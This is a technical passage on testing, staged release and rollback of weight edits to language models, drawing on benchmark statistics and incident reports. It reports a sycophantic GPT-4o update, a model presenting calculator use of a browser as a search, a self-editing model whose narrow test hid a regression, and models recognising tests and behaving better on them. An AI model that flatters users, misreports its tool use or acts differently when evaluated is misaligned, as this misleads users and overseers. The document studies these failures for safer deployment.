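Cacioli counts a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Scoring a single answer from each model gave a different picture. It flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) showed no reliable change, and it missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). (The abstract wrongly describes the 25% as a share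 of the unchanged questions.)

The index probably finds too many changes. Cacioli used one typical error, 0.085, for every question, so a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. That error is low because many questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Some of the 42% that single answers "missed" were therefore probably noise. In Cacioli's other comparison, between two Qwen models, the number of questions with worse results was no larger than shuffling the version labels could produce.

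For an important item, the developer can compare the two sets of answers directly. If the number of good replies falls from nine out of ten to four out of ten, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 3% of the time. But across 2,000 items, a 3% chance would produce many false alarms, so this check is best kept for a few items chosen in advance.

Verdicts that flip on normally stable questions deserve attention first, because run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain them. To shorten a benchmark, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times and removed the questions whose verdict never changed. With one compressed model, 2,472 verdicts had flipped on the full benchmark, including 356 on the removed questions.

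### Showing that a loss is small

A developer could pass an edit when tests find no significant loss of accuracy, or only when they show that any loss is below one point. These two rules can give opposite results. Suppose an edit causes 8 negative flips and 3 positive ones on 100 items, so accuracy falls by 5 points. If flips were equally likely in both directions, at least 8 of 11 would be negative 11% of the time, so the loss is not significant and the edit passes the first rule. It fails the second because the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −11 to +1 points, which includes losses far larger than one point. Under the first rule, a developer who tests fewer items is also more likely to pass a harmful edit, because a significant loss is harder to find.

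*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the margin before the test and checking that the whole interval lies above it. It advises basing the margin on a practical need or a known level of noise instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a two-point margin in advance for one comparison and kept it for every later accuracy comparison.

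Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules on a model tested in 32 categories with 512 items each. In one category, the model's loss was 0.2 points over the 2-point limit. The rule that blocks only significant losses released this model 99.7% of the time, while the rule that requires proof that the loss is small released it 2.6% of the time. Most of these releases would have done little extra harm because the loss was so close to the limit, but a developer who sets a limit presumably wants it to hold.

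The stricter rule often rejects good edits when the test has too few items. In the worked case, where two runs of the unedited model differ by 50 flips each way, an edit that changed nothing would pass the one-point margin only about half the time. It would need about 5,300 items to pass 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Some of their updates raised average accuracy from 94.8% to about 95.7%, but none passed, because there were only 35 to 37 test images for each digit.

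Testing many categories complicates both rules. If the developer checks 20 categories for a significant loss, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless edit will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, but this makes real harm easier to miss. In the simulation, the lenient rule with this kind of correction passed the harmful model 92.7% of the time for one category and 99.7% for 32.

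The stricter rule needs no such correction if the edit has to pass in every category. An edit that does too much harm in one category can pass only if the test for that category misses the harm, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good edit has more chances to fail. If it has a 95% chance of passing in each of 20 independent categories, it passes all of them only 36% of the time.

Testing many candidate edits calls for a correction. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to use the trial tests to choose one edit and put only that one through the final run.

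A single test on all the items together can miss damage in one area. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues found no significant loss across six benchmarks combined. They did find a significant loss when they tested the largest drop on any one benchmark, correcting for the six comparisons. They recommend running both tests and a third that combines the separate benchmark results.

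### What a clean result proves

Some failures are so serious that the developer wants to see none. But a model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure.

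| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The suite for the medicine edit has 100 conversations in which a new tablet has made the user's face swell. If the edited model handles all of them well, it could still fail in 3% of such conversations. At 10,000 such conversations a year, that would be 300 dangerous replies. The developer should therefore use at least 300 conversations here, and more if possible. The conversations also have to differ from each other, because 300 good replies to one message are little evidence of how the model handles other messages.

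### Zero tolerance and margins

According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues formalized the choice between zero tolerance and a margin by requiring an updated model's negative flip rate to be either zero or below a set constant. For a safety edit, a single limit for the whole suite would be a mistake. A limit of zero would block every edit, since even an unchanged model produces flips, and a margin would allow a few dangerous replies as long as other answers improved.

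Zero tolerance suits items where one bad reply could seriously hurt someone and the unedited model already answers reliably well. The list has to be short, because even if each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, 1,000 replies will include at least one failure 63% of the time. The developer should run the unedited model on the list first and treat any failure there as a separate fault to fix. A person should check every failure of the edited model, in case the judge made a mistake.

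Here is a possible set of rules for the medicine edit. The margins assume that two runs of the unedited model disagree on about 5% of items, as in the worked case.

| Layer | Items | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target tests | 200 | At most 4 bad replies, which puts the failure rate below 5% |
| Paraphrases and translations | 1,000 | At most 38 bad replies, which also puts the rate below 5% |
| Swollen face | 300 | No bad replies |
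| Other near neighbours | 400 | Loss shown to be below 4 points, and a person reads every negative flip |
| Full safety suite | 5,000 | No bad replies on a short list, and a loss below 1 point on the rest |
| General ability | 10,000 | Loss below 1 point |
| Random sample of past use | 2,000 | Loss below 2 points |

The developer should write these rules down before the final run, because someone who has already seen a loss of 1.4 points may be tempted to set the limit at 1.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that small permitted losses add up. Ten edits that each lose 0.9 points would all pass a one-point margin but together lose 9 points. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the original model as well as with the version before it.

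### Acceptance rules in weight-editing studies

In several 2026 studies, a language model edited weights and then decided whether to keep the result. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights. Each model answered the same mathematics problems with the same seeds before and after an edit, then saw how many answers had changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In its first session, the largest model, with 27 billion weights, could run only a few slow tests, and it withdrew its edit. In its second, with a lower limit on answer length, it ran more tests and submitted an edit that raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

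The researchers then added a check on reserved problems before each submission. The model withdrew in five of the next eight sessions. Two of the three edits it submitted produced significant gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. The high number of withdrawals is a good sign, because most edits should not pass.

Paired testing can fail, as it did for a smaller model in the same study. The 9-billion-weight version tested its edit only on problems that the unedited model got wrong, so the test could not reveal any negative flips. The model submitted the edit, and accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

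*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic rule to decide which edits to keep in a model with 0.8 billion weights. The rule kept an edit only if it raised the total number of correct answers on two batches of practice questions and did not lower the number on either batch. With 32 questions per batch and a required gain of one correct answer, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. Using 128 questions per batch and requiring a gain of three helped, but on one benchmark a third of the rounds that kept an edit still made the model worse.

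Luck explains much of this. Suppose a useless edit has a 20% chance of tying with the old model on a batch and is otherwise equally likely to do better or worse. It then has a 36% chance of doing no worse on either batch, and a 32% chance of passing, since an edit that ties on both doesn't pass. A round could try up to 12 edits, and if all 12 were useless, at least one would almost certainly pass. Ling and colleagues also reran the unedited model with different seeds to measure how much its score varied by chance. Most random edits scored within or below that range. A developer could use the same range to discard trial edits whose gains are small enough to be due to chance.

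The most thorough acceptance test in these studies is for a model that controls a robot arm. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit the model. The robot could turn on a stove, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". Astra changed the lists of numbers that represent 65 words or word fragments, moving them towards those for words the robot already understood. On 765 held-out instructions, success rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit repaired 48 failures and broke 4 of the 660 instructions that had previously succeeded, a negative flip rate of 0.6%. The improvement was highly significant by McNemar's test, even after a correction for having tested three edits.

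The researchers also ran 360 tests from six categories that the edit was not meant to affect, and no outcome changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems because none of those instructions contained an edited word, so the robot's model received exactly the same input as before. A harder test would use the edited words in instructions where they mean something else. The medicine edit leaves no input untouched, so testing it on unrelated categories could reveal damage.

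### What to do after a failure

If the edit fails, the unedited model stays in service. The developer should not keep rerunning the tests until the edit passes, because a bad edit will eventually pass by chance. Reruns are fine if the developer sets the number in advance and averages all the results. If the edit still fails, the developer can try to repair it by narrowing it, adding the cases it broke, or mixing the old and new weights.

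If an edit affects too many neighbouring conversations, the developer can narrow it by constraining its direction, as AlphaEdit does, by applying it to fewer layers, or by using a gate.

Adding the broken cases means training on them again with the unedited model's good replies or, in a method such as MEMIT, listing them among the outputs to preserve. Distillation is a related technique in which the new model learns to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to examples the old model got right. The target cases need less weight, because imitating the old model on them would bring back the fault.

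Mixing the weights is the quickest remedy to try, because it requires no further training:

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights.

The mixture is the edited model at α = 0 and the unedited model at α = 1. For a rank-one edit, it is W + (1 − α)uvᵀ, which is the same edit at strength s = 1 − α. In the toy medicine case, the full edit made the model send the ex-smoker to a doctor. The user who stopped their medicine gets the right response when 1 + 3s > 2 − 3s, so s must be above 1/6. The ex-smoker still gets praise when 2 − 1.5s > 1.5s, so s must be below 2/3. Any strength between these limits fixes the fault without this regression. A real model may have no such range, and a weaker safety edit may let the harmful behaviour return, so the developer has to repeat the target tests at each strength.

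Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* that mixing can reduce negative flips. They used small models that classify short texts, such as requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE), questions to a bank (Banking77) and news stories (AG News). They updated each model with either more examples or new categories. The flip rates below are shares of all test items.

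| Update | Flips after retraining from the start | Flips after further training of the old model | Flips after mixing | Accuracy, retrained and mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASSIVE, more examples | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 83.4% and 83.4% |
| Banking77, more examples | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 86.2% and 85.5% |
| AG News, more examples | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 88.0% and 88.0% |
| MASSIVE, new categories | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 83.9% and 83.2% |
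| Banking77, new categories | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 86.5% and 86.0% |
| AG News, new category | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 87.9% and 87.6% |

Part of the improvement came from starting with the old model instead of retraining from scratch. Mixing then cut the remaining flips by a third to a half in five of the six cases, with little loss of accuracy. It did not help when AG News gained a fourth category, because no mixture that kept the accuracy had fewer flips than retraining. Averaging several new models before mixing reduced flips further in most cases. Averaging 16 models this way lowered the flip rate to 0.7% for MASSIVE with more examples.

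Later results with language models are less encouraging. Harmon and colleagues mixed three models of about 7 billion weights with their earlier versions. Even a small share of the old weights made two of the models worse, one severely. The third improved only slightly. They suspect that training had moved the weights too far for mixing to work. A small weight edit leaves the two versions much closer together, so mixing is more likely to work. In the robot study, Astra moved some of the edited words only partway to their new meanings. This caused fewer regressions than replacing the old meanings completely, but the overall difference in success was not quite significant.

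Other methods change how the new model learns. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter that reduced negative flips between versions of language models by up to 40%, according to Cacioli. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that learn new categories. Adding categories tends to shrink the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's, so the method trains the model to keep that gap for the old categories. The same idea might help the medicine edit, where the model stops praising the ex-smoker because the gap between the two scores is so small that the edit reverses their order.

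Whichever repair the developer chooses, the repaired edit needs another final run on new held-out items.

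## Releasing an edited model in stages and rolling it back

An edit that passes its final run may still have broken something. The chance is about 17% by the earlier cautious estimate. Software companies face the same problem with every release, so to limit the damage they give the new version to a small share of users and compare it with the old version before going further. Programmers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of toxic gas.

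### How a canary release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services reliably, gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of the 20% they would see if they released it to everyone. Since 1% is easy to miss among ordinary errors, the engineers have to count errors separately for the canary, which runs the new version, and the control, which runs the old one.

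Google advises starting a canary with a small share of traffic and looking only for unmistakable failures such as crashes. If that stage goes well, engineers enlarge the canary and add subtler metrics. Each stage has to include busy hours and a representative mix of requests. Google suggests no more than about a dozen metrics, because each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour, and engineers start to ignore a system that keeps raising false alarms. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

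Comparing this week's figures with last week's is a poor substitute for a control, because people use a service differently on different days. Language models have this problem too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation.

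Google and Netflix built a free tool, Kayenta, to automate the comparison. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe how engineers send perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version and an equal share to freshly started copies of the old one, leaving the main service unchanged. They use fresh copies because a program that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks.

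Kayenta's standard judge checks each metric with the Mann-Whitney U test, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. The test pairs every canary reading with every control reading and counts how often the canary's is higher, which should be about half the time if nothing has changed. Kayenta then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the engineers set. The release continues if the score is good, can go to a person for review if it is marginal, and is rolled back to the old version if it fails.

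Both steps are too lenient for a safety edit. A metric passes if the judge detects no significant difference, but as in the offline tests, there may be too little data to detect one. In a weighted score, nine healthy metrics can also outweigh one bad one. Serious harms should be checked separately from the score, so that any one of them can stop the release.

Google warns that a reply from the canary can change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chat, the unedited model could continue a conversation that the edited model began. The developer can avoid this by assigning people, rather than messages, to a group and keeping them there.

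### An update that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent the files of detection rules that Falcon used to all customers at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that such a file contains configuration data and is "not code".

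On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a rule file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had crashed. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every test, and in the four rules of this type already released, the last field contained a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required that value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The checking software had approved the file because it was written as if the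 program would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike trusted the next release because the tests had passed and earlier releases had gone well. A canary release would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes, because crashed computers are easy to notice. As one of its remedies, the company now sends each new rule to successively larger groups of machines and monitors each group before moving on.

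A weights file is also data, so a company whose release rules cover only code could make the same mistake. The fast rollback protected computers that had not yet received the file, but it did not help those already stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting. It took ten days for the number of machines online to return to about 99% of its usual level.

### How rare a harm a canary can detect

Most regressions in a model's answers are much harder to notice than a crash. Suppose the canary and the control each handle 100,000 conversations a day, and an edit doubles the rate of some harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. After three days, the control should have about 30 cases and the canary about 60. If both models had the same rate of harm, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 0.2% of the time, so the developer can be fairly sure that the edit caused the increase.

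Now suppose the harm doubles from 1 in a million. The control has one case every ten days and the canary one every five. If a and b are the expected daily cases in the control and the canary, the difference reaches the usual 5% significance level after about

days = 3.84 × (a + b) ÷ (b − a)².

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, that is 115 days. The developer then has only about a 50% chance of detecting the change, because the observed difference falls short of the expected one about half the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 300 days.

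| Rate before doubling | Expected cases a day, control and canary | Time for an even chance of detection | Time for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 and 200 | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 1 day | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 and 2 | 12 days | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 and 0.2 | 115 days | 300 days |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the control group. If the developer can also count cases among the many users outside both groups, it will know the old rate almost exactly, and the 115 days will fall to about 40. However, this requires monitoring the whole service.

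A larger canary also shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before the evidence is clear. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful replies requires about 60 such replies in the canary, 30 more than the old model would have given, whether they take three days or 300 to appear. A small canary mainly limits the damage from common failures and from any delay in acting once the evidence is clear.

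These times assume that the developer finds every harmful reply and never flags a harmless one. Suppose an automatic monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 conversations. For the harm that doubles from 1 in 10,000, the daily counts become 110 and 120 instead of 10 and 20, and the developer needs nine days instead of one for an even chance of detecting the increase. If the developer relies on complaints instead, and users report a tenth of the cases, it takes 12 days.

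Tests written in advance cover rare and dangerous situations far more efficiently than a canary does. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who took a new tablet and now has a swollen face, the canary will include about one a day. It would take most of a year to collect 300 such conversations, the number in the final run.

The developer should set the length of each stage in advance. A developer who checks the metrics daily for five days, and stops the release the first time they look significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless edit. Routine metrics should therefore be judged only at the end of a stage. But the developer should pause the release at once if the model gives even one reply that could seriously injure someone. The developer can then run the same conversation on the unedited model several times to see whether it also gives dangerous replies.

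For a product with 10 million conversations a day, a possible schedule is:

| Share using the edited model, with an equal control | Length | Doubling that the stage has a 90% chance of detecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 days | From 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 3 days | From 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 6 days | From 1 in a million |

Smaller companies can't do this. With 10,000 conversations a day split evenly between the two models, even the doubling from 1 in 10,000 would take 60 days to detect.

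### Staged releases that missed a fault

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, even though it had first tested the update on a small group of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update led the model to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It combined several changes to the model's training, so it was much broader than a typical weight edit.

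The three kinds of check gave different results. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In the trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly warned about sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

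A longer trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged such trials by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by a signal it had trained the model to improve. A canary needs at least one measure that wasn't used to make the edit, for the same reason that the final run needs held-out tests.

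The full release also left little time to react. OpenAI began it on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the trial figures look good.

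Anthropic also used canary groups, but they missed three faults in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the faults to the software and settings used to run Claude models, not to the weights. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for very long conversations. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

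Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests probably also made the decline harder to detect. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only 16 items in a test of 2,000, fewer than the 50 that changed from right to wrong by chance in the earlier example. User reports were confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

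The remaining fault appeared when Anthropic removed a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word fragment. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. A company that uses an output filter while it prepares a weight edit could repeat this mistake by removing the filter on the day it releases the edit. Removing the filter is a separate change, so it needs its own stage.

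In the spring of 2026, Anthropic again traced complaints to changes outside the weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a new line in the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. A separate bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because of an internal experiment that customers didn't have. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and plans to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

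Staging worked better at OpenAI a few months later. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use by OpenAI employees revealed failures that the tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards. A small group of users was enough because the company monitored what the model did as well as whether people liked it.

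### Running the edited model unseen

A developer can also test an edited model on real messages without showing users its answers, which Google calls traffic teeing. The service sends each message to both the old and edited models, returns the old model's answer to the user, and keeps the edited model's answer only for comparison.

Because both models answer the same messages, the developer can compare their answers in pairs, which helps most with rare harms. Suppose the old model fails in 1 in a million conversations, and the edited model repeats all of those failures and adds an equal number of new ones. At 100,000 conversations a day, six new failures would take about 60 days to appear. If the models were equally harmful, all six differences would be failures by the same model only 3% of the time. If the models answered separate groups of messages, the developer would need 115 days for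 an even chance of detecting the same change. The time saved will be smaller with real models, because random sampling keeps them from failing on exactly the same messages.

If the unseen model can take actions, such as sending emails or making purchases, the developer has to disconnect those tools or replace them with imitations. Otherwise, the user may pay twice for the same purchase. Running both models roughly doubles the computing needed for the traffic they share.

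A more basic limitation of an unseen run is that users never respond to the edited model's answers. The edited model might urge a user to call a doctor, then give in and praise the user's decision when they object. The run can't reveal this because the user is replying to the old model.

### Replaying past conversations

Replay does much the same with stored conversations, so the developer can use it before any release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's version. Williams and colleagues give the steps:

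1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep everything up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed set of automatic graders, and use the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

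The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and they could compare replay with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the real service.

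Replay also helps with safety testing because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better on them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it answered yes for about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of items from standard tests.

The results are less encouraging for a small edit. Overall, replay was no better at forecasting GPT-5.4's rates than assuming that nothing would change. Replay beat that assumption in only 3 of the 9 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a good weight edit should leave most categories in that range. Developers can improve their chances of an accurate forecast by replaying the unedited model on the same conversations and comparing the results, since any constant error in the replay software would affect both models.

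OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Its version produces one new reply per conversation, so it too would miss a model that gives in when the user argues. Simulating further replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those experiments covered OpenAI's own categories of misbehaviour, and sycophancy may depend more than they do on how a user pushes back.

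The privacy costs of these methods differ:

| Method | What it adds | What it misses | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary | How people respond to the edited model | Rare harms, and anything the metrics leave out | Checking live conversations for harm |
| Unseen parallel run | A paired comparison on current messages | Users' responses to the new answers | Processing messages a second time and storing answers nobody requested |
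| Replay | A forecast before any user is exposed | New ways of using the model | Keeping old conversations and reusing them for tests |

OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow the company to improve its models with their data, and automatically removed names and account details. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and temporary chats. These exclusions protect users but also bias the sample. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may well ask it in a temporary chat, so replay could underrepresent the conversations that matter most for the medicine edit. Removing names also doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because a rare illness and a home town together can identify a person.

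A developer with no stored conversations can base its forecasts on public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Weighing delay against a faulty fix

Every day spent on a canary is another day on which most users have the unedited model, with its known fault. System administrators have the same dilemma when a security patch arrives, and Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, put it into a formula. They recommend installing a patch as soon as

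chance the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from that.

The risk that a patch causes trouble falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. The risk of leaving the hole unpatched rises as more attackers learn about it. The best time to patch is when the two risks are equal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* (2021) recommends a timeframe that matches an organisation's exposure and the level of threat it faces.

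The risk of releasing a weight edit doesn't fall just because time passes. Nobody else is trying the edit, so the developer learns nothing by waiting unless a canary or a replay is running. Whether the harm from leaving the fault in place grows depends on the fault. If people are sharing a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, the danger grows daily, as with a security hole. The medicine fault does about the same harm every day.

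Suppose the unedited model gives dangerous praise to 100 users a day, the edit would stop all of it, and there is a 17% chance that the edit introduces a regression. If a regression would produce h equally dangerous replies a day, releasing the edit to everyone would add 0.17 × h dangerous replies a day on average and prevent 100. On these figures alone, the developer should release the edit immediately unless h could exceed about 600, which is six times the harm of the original fault.

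Running a canary at 1% for three days means the old model gives about 300 more dangerous replies. If the canary would catch 80% of the remaining regressions and finds none, the chance that the edit carries one drops from 17% to about 4%, and the break-even point for h rises to about 2,600. Whether that is worth the 300 replies depends on how bad a regression could be. It would be reasonable to skip the canary for an edit that might make the model too cautious about sugar, but not for one that might make it tell somebody with a swollen face to go back to taking their tablets.

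A stopgap reduces harm while developers test a fix. If an output filter blocks 80% of the replies containing dangerous praise, about 60 reach users during three days of testing instead of 300. OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt for a similar purpose while it restored the old GPT-4o.

### What rolling back requires

The quickest way to roll back an edit is to switch between two running systems. In blue/green deployment, as Google describes it, one system serves users while the other stands ready, and engineers can move traffic back at any moment. Running both takes twice the resources, which is expensive for a large model, but this is necessary only until the developer is confident that the edit works.

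The developer has to store the exact unedited weights, because subtracting the edit from the new weights may not recover them after rounding. In the 16-bit format that most language models use, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.000 gives a result that rounds back to 1.000, so the edit leaves that weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996 instead of the original 1.000.

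Anthropic's incidents show that, to restore the old behaviour, a developer needs the old system prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software as well as the old weights. The developer also has to delete any internal states saved while the edited model was running, or the old model will continue from the edited model's calculations. If the product remembers facts about its users between conversations, the edited model may have written some of those memories, and a rollback won't remove them.

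Later edits make it harder to roll back an earlier one. Suppose the third of five edits turns out to be harmful. The developer computed the fourth and fifth on a model that already contained the third, so removing only the third creates a combination that nobody has tested. Going back to the version before the third edit is more predictable, but it also removes two good fixes.

The biggest difference from ordinary software is that rolling back a safety edit restores the harmful behaviour that made the edit necessary, whereas withdrawing a faulty new feature restores a program that worked acceptably. The harmful behaviour may also be more dangerous than before if the release notes have publicised it. If the medicine edit is rolled back, the model will again praise people for stopping their tablets.

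The developer should therefore decide before release which regressions are worse than the original fault, and plan a better response to them than a rollback alone. It could restore the old weights and add a filter that blocks the original fault. It could also run both models and send only conversations about stopping medicine to the edited one, which limits a regression to those conversations if the program sorting them is accurate. For a mild regression, it may be best to leave the edit in place, stop enlarging the canary and work on a repair. The developer should rehearse whichever plan it chooses, since GPT-4o's rollback took a day even with the old model available.

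A company can't release an edit in stages or roll it back once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download. It can post a corrected file and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the copies on their computers, and models that others have built from the old file will keep the fault. It can't recall a harmful edit either, so a company that also runs the model on its own servers should complete the canary release there before publishing the edited weights. Even on a company's own service, customers who chose to stay on an older version won't receive a safety edit until they move or the company retires that version.

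### The record to keep for each edit

An edit can stay in use after people have forgotten why they made it. The fault it fixed may also return in the next model, because a company usually trains that model separately and the edit doesn't carry over.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured metaphors about such creatures. Answers with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and it could reinforce itself because OpenAI reused some of the models' own writing as training data. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started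 training before anyone found the cause. The habit returned, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it.

A record for each edit makes this kind of return less likely. Here is what one might contain for the medicine edit:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Reason | The model praises users who stop prescribed medicine on their own; the report that revealed it and the date |
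| Owner | A named person who can pause the release, and a deputy |
| Starting point | The exact version of the unedited model, with a checksum (a short code that reveals any change to the file) |
| Changed tensors | Which tables of weights the edit altered, by what method and at what strength |
| Predictions | The list of related conversations that the edit might disturb |
| Tests | The test items, the judge, the settings and the pass marks, all dated before the final run |
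| Results | Every negative flip, the comparison of two unedited runs, and the trial edits that failed |
| Release | The dates and size of each stage, the stopping rules and anything that triggered them |
| Rollback | Where the old version is, how to restore it, and which filter to switch on with it |
| Later faults | Regressions that users found, and whether they were on the list of predictions |
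| Next training run | Who will carry the fix over, and which runs and data sets already contain the fault |

The entry for changed tensors lets a later engineer see whether two edits change the same weights. Comparing each tensor's checksum before and after an edit can also confirm that nothing else changed.

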